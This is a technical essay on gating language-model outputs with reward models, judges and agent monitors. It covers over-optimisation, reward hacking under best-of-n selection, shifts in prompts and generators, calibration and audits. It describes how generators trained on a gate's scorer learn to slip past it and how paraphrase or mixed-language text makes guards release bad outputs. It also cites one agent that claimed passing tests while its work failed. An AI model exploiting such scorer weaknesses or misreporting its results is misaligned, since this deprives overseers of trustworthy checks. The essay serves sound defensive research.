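For a prompt with some good outputs, let p be the share of outputs that are correct, τ the share of correct outputs that pass the gate, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. Iyengar's formula for the probability of releasing a correct answer within N tries is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one output passes, which rises with N. The fraction a/s is the share of passing outputs that are correct, and retries can't improve it.

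Retries also change which prompts get an answer. Take 100 prompts. On 90 of them, half the outputs are right, and on the other ten, none are. The gate passes every right output and 1% of wrong ones:

| Maximum tries | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 86 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 89 | 1.8 | 2.0% |
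| 100 | 89 | 7.2 | 7.5% |

Increasing the number of tries from 10 to 100 adds almost no right answers but quadruples the number of wrong ones, because nearly all the prompts that remain after 10 tries are ones the model has almost no chance of answering correctly.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the share of wrong programs among those that passed a set of tests rose with the number of tries allowed. Models resampled programs for the HumanEval benchmark until one passed the original tests, and a more thorough test suite then showed which of the passing programs were correct. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computation was treated as free. When the harm was set high enough,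 it was best not to try at all.

The 63% figure depends on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that the gate misses every bad output on 1% of prompts and catches every one on the rest. The average miss rate is the same, but after 100 tries a bad output gets through on only 1% of the hopeless prompts. Real gates probably fall somewhere in between, and a developer has to test many outputs for the same prompt to find out where.

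A second gate adds less protection when it shares the first gate's errors. If two gates each miss 1% of bad outputs independently, both miss the same one 0.01% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad outputs passes is about 1%. If they miss the same outputs, the chance is 63%, the same as with one gate. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of these answers fooled at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, the same change cut that share by about a quarter.

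A cap on retries limits the chance of releasing a bad output, whether or not the errors are correlated, because that chance is at most the number of tries times the miss rate at each try. With a 1% miss rate, five tries keep it to at most 5%. The cap has to include the times a user presses "regenerate". It should also be lower if the generator is given the reason its last output was blocked, since it may then fix only the problems the gate flagged.

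The threshold can also rise with the number of attempts, as in Rho and Lee's experiment. Iyengar found that when a coding agent had only one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified issue, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches. The best plan was to use no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter gate for four or more. This calculation treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, so it doesn't apply where errors do harm.

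### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements at OpenAI in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected or trained outputs to score well on the small models, and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the true reward followed these curves:

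- Best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial gain and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises d only from 1.9 to 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Independent normal noise can't explain the decline after the peak, because quality would keep rising with the score if that were the only error. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data.

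Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has little left to gain and may do harm. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The √log M curve fitted the peak rewards well, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, although for the smallest scorers log M fitted about equally well. Either way, data helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

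The harm that extra samples can do depends on where the scorer's errors are. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from picking the highest score grows at least in proportion to √N times the reward model's error, so quadrupling the samples doubles this minimum loss. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that as N grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. The example with the 10-point errors is an exception. Quality falls to about 0.9 with 3,000 candidates but recovers to 2.5 with 100,000, because the highest score then goes to the best of about 100 overrated outputs. Still, when quality declined in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with trained reward models, it typically did so after a single peak.

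Some scorers stay accurate when they select among many answers. Iyengar tested a combined score from Weaver, a system that pools many weak judges and reward models. When it picked among 4 to 64 answers to MATH-500 problems, 86% to 93% of its choices were right, compared with about 81% for a gate based on single judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. A scorer that stays accurate under selection on one kind of problem may therefore not do so on another.

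### What the remedies achieved

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the number of samples at which true quality peaks. It can also keep the number fixed and pick an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always taking the top-scoring one. In a test where the scorer was made wrong only about the top 5% of outputs, picking this way raised the average true reward by about 10% once there were 50 or more samples. HedgeTune needs some outputs with trusted grades. Yano and colleagues estimate the best number of samples from the scores alone, by splitting the scores into two bell curves and assuming that the higher-scoring one contains the right answers. This improved accuracy and reduced computation on problems where extra samples hurt, but it didn't improve accuracy where they helped.

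Softening the selection helped less with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions and found that no single setting was best for both safety and task completion across all types of scorer error.

**Several scorers.** In the earlier example, averaging four scorers with independent noise would raise the winner's quality from 1.8 to 2.2, but only to 2.0 if half the noise variance were common to all four. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. The title of one of these papers includes the more limited claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The reason may be that scorers in an ensemble make some of the same mistakes, as the eight judges did. Disagreement within an ensemble can also help detect unfamiliar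 inputs.

**Staying close to the original outputs.** In Gao and colleagues' training runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve true reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a selection rule that limits how far the chosen outputs drift from the generator's usual ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that the rule prevents the decline at large N but rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

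**Pessimistic scores.** Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual outputs individually. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error serves as a penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

They sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at 512:

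| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that also supplied its training prompts. On the two harder benchmarks, it worked better without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model's scores hurt performance there. Part of the benefit may come from the penalty favouring answers in the usual format. A penalty for unusual answers could also reject a correct but original solution.

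These results favour a small cap on samples as the default, because it takes little compute and limits the effect of every kind of scorer error. Pessimistic scores have the strongest results among the methods that still use hundreds of samples, but that evidence comes from one small generator.

### Training the generator on the gate's scorer

The reasons to use the same scorer in training and at the gate are mainly practical. The generator learns to avoid outputs that the gate would block, so there are fewer retries and refusals. The gate's scorer may also be the best one available, and a worse training signal can produce a worse generator. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, which were graded by language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's final score on real unit tests was 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached when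 trained on the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the test score peaked early and then fell while the judge's own scores kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, but the contrast suggests that keeping the better scorer out of training may produce a worse generator.

The argument against training a generator on the gate's scorer is that it can remove the failures the gate detects and leave the ones it misses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, and the gate blocks 90 of them and releases ten. The developer then trains the generator on the scorer until the gate no longer blocks anything. In the best case, the 90 detectable failures become good outputs. Users still see ten bad outputs per 1,000, but the gate now misses all the bad outputs instead of a tenth of them. In a worse case, 30 of the 90 become failures the scorer can't detect, so users see 40. The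 gate blocks nothing in either case, so the developer can't tell the two apart from its logs.

Even if the generator doesn't learn to exploit the scorer, its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models also passed stronger generators' wrong answers more often. That difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer should therefore reset the threshold after training, whichever scorer the training used. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which theirs could not.

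Collecting new labels during training can reduce the harm from unfamiliar outputs, but not from ordinary noise. If the developer divides training into k equal rounds and trains a new scorer on fresh labels before each round, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that true reward will be higher by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add up.

None of these experiments directly tested keeping the gate scorer out of training. The best evidence for doing so is indirect and comes from the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, where the unit tests revealed the decline because the generator hadn't trained on them. A second learned scorer could do the same only if its errors differ from the first one's, so it should have a different base model and different training labels. The developer also has to avoid using the gate scorer to filter training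 data or choose between versions of the generator, because both uses also favour outputs that it overrates.

Using the same scorer for training and gating is often reasonable when the gate only saves computation, because a test suite or an expert will still check the finished work. If the gate is the last check before harm, a separate scorer is worth some loss in training quality. In both cases, the developer should regularly grade a random sample of released outputs, because a falling block rate can mean either that the generator has improved or that it has learned to get past the gate.

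## New prompts, new generators and scores that stop being valid

Outputs can become different from those a developer used to tune a gate, even when nobody selects or trains them to pass it. Users ask new questions, the developer installs a new model, or the rules for a good answer change. The scorer still gives every output a score, but a single score doesn't show whether it still indicates the same quality as before.

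### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a company uses algebra questions to tune a gate for a maths tutoring chatbot. If pupils start asking about statistics, the scorer may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones.

The base rate can also change while everything else stays the same. If the company added wrong answers to its test set until they made up 10% of it, but only 1% of answers in real use are wrong, the scorer will overestimate how likely those answers are to be wrong.

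If schools start requiring pupils to show their working, the grading standard changes, and the answer "x = 4" becomes unacceptable even though its text is the same.

Finally, the company may replace the generator. If the old model completed a half-finished proof correctly 30% of the time and the new one does so 80% of the time, the value of that prefix rises from 0.3 to 0.8 even though the text hasn't changed.

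Some of these changes take more work to repair than others. A formula can correct for a new base rate. The company can regrade its old outputs to meet a new standard. With a new generator, the old grades of finished answers remain correct, but the company needs new completions to re-estimate the values of prefixes. New prompts require both new outputs and new grades.

### Correcting for a new base rate

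By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is unacceptable are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the output is of bad outputs than of good ones. If only the mix of good and bad outputs changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same. With π as the base rate,

new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

Take an output with an estimated risk of 50% where 10% of outputs are unacceptable. Its odds are 1. If the base rate falls to 1%, the new odds are

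1 × (0.01/0.99)/(0.1/0.9) = 1/11

and the risk is 1/12, or about 8%. A gate that should block anything with a risk above 50% would now have to wait until the uncorrected estimate reached 92%.

The correction matters when the developer states the threshold as a probability. A gate designed to limit false blocks doesn't need it if good outputs look the same as before, because the same share of them still falls below a given threshold.

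A developer can estimate the new base rate from the share of outputs that the gate blocks. If the gate catches 80% of bad outputs and falsely blocks 2% of good ones, it blocks 9.8% of outputs at a base rate of 10% and 2.8% at a base rate of 1%. The block rate can also fall because the gate is missing more bad outputs, so the developer should check the estimate by grading a random sample of outputs. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten bad outputs, and the estimated base rate would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

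### One monitor in four settings

The coding-agent gate that Liang and colleagues built shows how far a threshold can miss its target when the tasks change. They trained the monitor on 61,315 short excerpts from runs of GPT-5.6 agents on 4,867 programming tasks. They copied each run's final grade to all its excerpts, labeling those from failed runs ABORT and those from successful runs CONTINUE, or DELIVER in the last two steps. Training raised a single monitor's AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.49 to 0.61, and averaging five copies raised it to 0.62.

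To set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, Liang and colleagues recorded the highest risk estimate in each of 90 successful runs on other tasks from the training collection. Five percent of 90 is 4.5, which they rounded down to four, and they placed the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these maxima, at 0.876. For runs by a second agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they kept the same monitor but set a new threshold with 76 successful Sonnet runs, 51 from Verified and 25 from SWE-bench Pro. They tested both thresholds on tasks that they hadn't used to set them:

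| Agent and benchmark | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped | AUC | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Verified | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.622 | −4.5% |
| Luna, Pro | 27.8% | 43.5% | 0.614 | −24.2% |
| Sonnet, Verified | 0% | 0% | 0.561 | +0.2% |
| Sonnet, Pro | 8.4% | 19.8% | 0.579 | −30.6% |

The AUC here compares runs that have cost about the same so far, so a monitor can't score well merely because failing runs tend to be long. The AUC for Luna is almost equal on the two benchmarks, yet the gate stopped 28 times as large a share of successful runs on Pro as on the other benchmark. AUC doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores within a benchmark. If every risk estimate on Pro were 0.1 higher, the AUC would be unchanged, but a successful run that peaked at 0.80 would cross the threshold.

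Liang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that successful Luna runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 tool steps compared with 13 on Verified, and each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. The second is that successful runs may have had higher scores on Pro. The difference in length alone seems too small to explain much. A 13-step run gets three checks and a 16-step run gets four, while successful and failed runs together averaged 4.6 checks on Verified and 5.9 on Pro. If each check were as unlikely to stop a successful run on Pro as on Verified, the extra checks would raise the share of successful runs stopped from 1.0% to only about 1.3%. The two causes may be connected. The monitor receives the step count, and failed runs were longer than successful ones, so a long successful run may get a high risk estimate partly because of its length.

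Misleading prefixes led to some of the gate's mistakes. An agent working on the scikit-learn library spent several steps trying to recover a broken terminal session, and by step 20 the gate's risk estimate was 0.955, but the agent later solved the task. Another agent reported that its local tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. The gate's risk estimate for that agent never exceeded 0.55, but its work failed the benchmark's tests.

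Three GPT-5.6 judges had the same threshold problem as this monitor. With thresholds from the same 90 runs, they stopped 8% to 11% of Luna's successes on Verified and 12% to 21% on Pro, all above the 5% target. Sonnet's threshold did better because it came partly from the benchmarks on which Liang and colleagues tested it. Over both benchmarks, the gate stopped nine of Sonnet's 433 successful runs, or 2.1%, but all nine were on Pro. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that a similar gate, which uses a probe on the agent's hidden states, kept a share of successes within one standard deviation of its target in all six configurations. That result requires calibration runs from the same source as the new runs, which Luna's threshold for Pro didn't have.

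Whether a gate pays for itself depends on three quantities:

cost per solve with the gate / cost per solve without it = (1 − g + m)/(1 − r)

The gate lowers the cost per solved task if g exceeds m + r, where g is the share of the agent's costs that the gate avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same costs, and r is the share of would-be successful runs that the gate stops. Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of Sonnet's runs on Verified, with an AUC of 0.747, and avoided 16% of the agent's costs. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. For Luna on Pro, the small monitor cut total spending by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%. The Pro results cover only three code repositories, so the figures could be quite different on others.

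### Rewording

A change in wording alone can move a score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 alterations to a standard reward-model benchmark, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, none of which should change which of two answers is better. In the benchmark's maths problems, the right answer always put its result in a box and the wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. After 18 of the 28 alterations, the reward model with the best original accuracy was no longer the best. Some alterations drastically changed the scores without changing which answer scored higher. That could affect a gate with a fixed threshold, though not a choice between two answers.

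Their repair adds a term to the training loss for a rated answer y and its paraphrase y′:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human rating, and the second term penalises different scores for the same content. On difficult chat questions, this penalty reduced the loss of accuracy from the alterations from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. It also helped with alterations that weren't paraphrases, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

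Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, also tested whether paraphrasing a reply changes a safety guard's verdict. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, although both are refusals. Across six guards, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently called safe, but on 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. Some of the unsafe percentages are simple fractions, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that those groups contained few replies. The same small language model also wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed it. Still, rewording appears to cause false releases much more often than false blocks.

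Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the common target mostly led the guards to label everything safe, which made them consistent but useless. A more cautious target reduced flips and lowered the ECE by up to 40%. The training carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger versions of LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian, unsafe verdicts flipped less often after training, but the flip rate for confident safe verdicts rose from 6% to 10% for LLaMA Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

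### Other languages

A prompt's language appears to be one source of the offsets that shift reward-model scores without affecting comparisons. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four judges the same questions and answers, professionally translated, in 23 languages. Scores were systematically higher in languages with less training data, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom.

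One test of a gate used a single threshold, the median score, for all languages. Even when accuracy in choosing the better answer exceeded 95%, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages. On safety questions, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A bad answer to the question of why free speech leads to hate speech scored −4.51 in English and was blocked, but scored +3.57 in Ukrainian and was released.

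Separate thresholds for each language would remove most of this difference, but the gate would then have to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Because English answers score lower, the English threshold is lower, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%. A user could do this on purpose to get past the gate. Applying the strictest threshold whenever the language is unclear would be safer, but it would cause more false blocks.

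### Newer generators

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. On competition mathematics, every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers. Those answers may be harder to judge, so the effect of retraining is more informative. Judges trained on the newer answers were more accurate on them than judges trained on the older answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

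Judges transferred better from newer answers to older ones than the other way round. Those trained on newer answers judged old ones about as well as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers often worked about as well as training a new one. A developer who changes the generator will therefore probably need to retrain the scorer, but can usually use the retrained one for both generators during the changeover. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models.

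### Scorers that transfer well

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that ordinary reward models ranked paraphrased answers perfectly in controlled tests. Implicit reward models, which calculate a score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the words, often did worse because they depend more on the exact wording.

*M-RewardBench* (2024), the source of the translations that Zhou and colleagues used, found that reward models were significantly worse outside English, but there are also favourable results. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons did better on average in other languages than models trained on comparisons in those languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model and a newer judge both beat M-RewardBench's original baselines. All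 these studies tested ranking, so their results are compatible with the large differences in pass rates that Zhou and colleagues measured.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a generative critic, which writes out its estimate as text, with a standard critic that outputs a number directly. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on problems like those in training, and less than half the standard critic's on harder AIME problems. Writing the text takes more computation at every check, so a generative critic is better suited to a gate that checks only a few times than to one that checks at every token.

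### Errors that leave no trace

A developer can discover that a threshold has stopped working only by comparing the gate's decisions with outcomes, but when the gate blocks a run, nobody sees how that run would have ended. Liang and colleagues could count false blocks only because they let every run finish and then worked out where the gate would have stopped it.

On Pro, Luna solved 144 of 213 tasks (68%) without a gate. The same gate would have stopped 70 of those runs, including 40 that succeeded. Of the other 143 runs, 104 succeeded (73%). In live use, the developer would have seen a higher success rate and a lower bill, with no record of the 40 lost solutions.

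Recalibrating a gate only on the runs it let through makes it stricter each time. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that stops 5% of successful runs, collects new successes with the gate on, and resets the threshold to stop 5% of those. The new successes all passed the old threshold, so the new one has to be stricter to stop any of them. After ten rounds, the gate would stop about 40% of the runs that would otherwise succeed (1 − 0.95^10), although each round aimed for 5%.

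Companies that detect fraud have the same problem. A talk abstract from PyData, a series of data-science conferences, explains that the payments company Stripe can't observe whether a transaction it blocked was fraudulent. If Stripe trained only on the transactions it let through, the data would contain too little fraud, and new models would lose the ability to detect it. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains that Stripe can add randomness to live decisions so that some outcomes become visible.

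Statistical modelling can't fully replace those outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies a rule that releases product changes without a live experiment if they score well enough in offline tests. The rule depends only on a recorded score, so the developer can estimate how scores relate to results from the changes that did get an experiment. But the paper proves that, without audits, the data can't be used to test whether the rule's stated error rate holds for the changes it released. The developer of a gate could likewise extrapolate from the success rates of released outputs to lower scores, but couldn't check the extrapolation.

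### Letting some outputs finish

With *shadow completion*, the system records the gate's decision but lets the generator finish. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this for a rule that ends model evaluations early. In one shadow run, the system ran all 250 planned trials and recorded that the rule would have stopped at trial 20. Running a new gate this way for a few weeks measures both kinds of error on real prompts. It uses all the computation the gate would have saved, and the checks add to that. If the gate is meant to prevent harm, the system must also hide the completed text from the user, and an agent has to finish in an isolated copy of its environment, where it can't send emails or delete real files.

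After the trial period, the developer can complete a random sample of the stopped outputs. If the gate stops 1,000 runs and 20 of the 100 that the developer completes succeed, the developer would estimate about 200 false blocks, with a standard error of about 40. This audit uses a tenth of the computation that the gate saved. Finished answers that the gate withheld are easier to audit because they only need grading, which mainly takes the reviewer's time.

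A developer may prefer to audit doubtful cases more often. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 stopped runs were just past the threshold, and 40% of those would have succeeded, compared with 5% of the other 800. The true number of false blocks is 80 + 40 = 120. If the developer completes half of the doubtful runs and 5% of the others, 42 of the 140 completed runs succeed. That is 30%, far above the true 12%. Weighting each success by one over its own audit probability gives the right number:

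40/0.5 + 2/0.05 = 80 + 40 = 120

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends recording the audit probability with every decision. It also warns that human reviewers can disagree or share preferences for certain writing styles, and the weights can't correct that.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests how to spread a limited number of labels over time. Its method reserves some labels for periodic audits and briefly collects extra ones after a surprising result. With 100 labels and audits that favoured certain examples, the method recovered within ten batches of data in 64% to 80% of trials, depending on the change. It makes sense to keep some audits on a fixed schedule for a gate too, because a scorer that has become confidently wrong may not produce surprising results.

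Auditing to measure errors takes much less reviewing than auditing to prevent them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as its baseline for keeping the error rate below α. If a reviewer checks and corrects a random 95% of decisions, at most 5% can remain wrong on average, even if the AI system is always wrong. But random auditing at this rate saves only 5% of the reviewing. To save more, the system has to use its scores to choose which decisions to check, and the result depends on how good the scores are.

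### Deferring when the scorer is unsure

If a scorer could detect when an output is unlike its training data, the gate could pass that output to a stronger model. A common way to estimate this is to train several scorers and measure how much their scores differ. That works for scorers that predict a probability of success, but it can mislead with reward models trained on comparisons. In the earlier example, two reward models gave the answer "Canberra" scores of 5 and 1, which an ensemble would treat as high uncertainty, even though both models put it 3 points above "Sydney".

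Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, avoid this problem by scoring pairs of answers, because the offset cancels in a comparison. Their model also estimates how far a pair is from its training data, using the model's internal representation of the pair. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that acts as the judge. They trained the scorer on 6,766 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks of other questions:

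| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

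On RewardBench, sending the judge 42% of the pairs gave most of its benefit and took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds for sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the share of pairs sent understates the share of time needed. The uncertainty estimate predicted mistakes only fairly weakly. Xu and colleagues report on their conference poster that its correlation with accuracy was −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, which helps explain why the system still had to send so many pairs on RM-Bench.

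A gate usually has one output and no second answer to compare it with. The developer could use the same kind of distance estimate with a scorer trained on absolute labels, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that. Deferral also helps only where the judge is more accurate than the small model. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the small model was right 95.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%. A developer who consults the judge only on unfamiliar outputs also needs to calibrate it separately on such outputs.

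Deferral can still work with poorly calibrated scores if the developer fixes the share of cases to defer, as in the earlier example of sending the most doubtful tenth of a guard's verdicts to a reviewer. Such a rule relies on how the scores rank the verdicts, and in *CorrectGuard* that ranking stayed useful whether the guard was weak or strong.

### Reweighting and recalibrating

When a developer knows how the prompts have changed, *weighted conformal* methods can adjust the threshold without new grades. They weight each good calibration output by its kind of prompt's share of current use divided by that kind's share of the calibration data. If hard prompts made up 20% of the calibration data and now make up 50% of current use, an output for a hard prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one for an easy prompt gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

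Weighting makes the data less informative. If only ten of 100 good calibration outputs came from hard prompts, the weighted sample is about as precise as 68 equally weighted outputs. Weighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that are missing from the calibration data. The method also assumes that the generator and the grading standard have not changed. For the coding monitor, Liang and colleagues would have had to estimate how common each type of Pro task was in their calibration set, which is difficult with free text and only 90 runs.

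Similar weights can adapt a scorer to a changed generator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original generator's outputs gives inconsistent estimates for a generator that training has since changed, meaning that more of the same data wouldn't correct them. Its method retrains the reward model at intervals and weights each old output by the current generator's probability of producing it divided by the original generator's. This produced better summaries and chat replies than baseline methods did. The method requires the original generator's probability for every training output, and the weights can become extreme. If the new generator makes each token of a 500-token answer 2% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.02^500, or about 20,000. The method therefore suits gradual changes during training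 better than a switch to another model.

Routine recalibration makes fewer assumptions because it uses new grades. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to monitor the distribution of scores, the share of outputs rejected, disagreement between scorers, and outputs with high scores but little independent support. These signs need no grades, so they can appear within hours, but they don't show whether the scorer is still right. A rise in low scores could mean that the generator has become worse or that users have switched to a language in which the scorer gives lower scores. Grading a fresh sample shows which. The survey also recommends recording the version of every prompt, rubric and threshold, since changing any of them changes what a score means.

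Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking, so setting a new threshold for Sonnet didn't raise the monitor's low AUC on Sonnet's runs. A correction fitted to one set of problems may also fail on the next, as happened with process reward models on AIME problems and with Platt scaling on new kinds of prompt. Of these responses, regular random audits followed by recalibration have the weakest assumptions and should come first. Deferral is a useful addition when a better judge exists, and weighting is mainly for known changes in the mix of prompts.

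### A cautious bound on harm

All these methods address a shift that has already happened or that the developer can describe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a limit on risk that holds even while the data are changing. They consider many *theories*, each a complete model of how the data arise and how likely an action is to cause harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability from the data so far. The gate then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging the theories' predictions.

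Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the probability that an action will cause harm at 1%, 20% and 90% respectively. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.6%, so a gate with a 5% limit would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest prediction from any plausible theory as the bound. They count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. With α = 0.05, the 9% theory qualifies and the 1% theory doesn't, so the bound is 20% and the gate blocks the action. With α = 0.005, all three qualify and the bound is 90%.

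They prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this bound, however long the system runs. The proof uses a form of Ville's inequality, as does the limit on repeated checks. One divided by the posterior of the true theory never rises on average, so the chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory counts as plausible, and the highest plausible risk is at least the true one. If the three theories in the example started with equal priors, α = 0.05 would give a guarantee of just under 85%, and α = 0.005 one of just under 98.5%.

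The bound doesn't require data from a fixed source, so in principle it can still hold for new prompts or a new generator. But one of the theories must correctly describe the world, including how it changes, and must have a prior probability above zero. The calculation also needs exact posteriors over all the theories. A handful of neural scorers meets neither condition, so taking the lowest score from an ensemble uses the same idea but doesn't provide the guarantee.

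Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a small simulated problem. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a gate that averaged the predictions of the possible rules.

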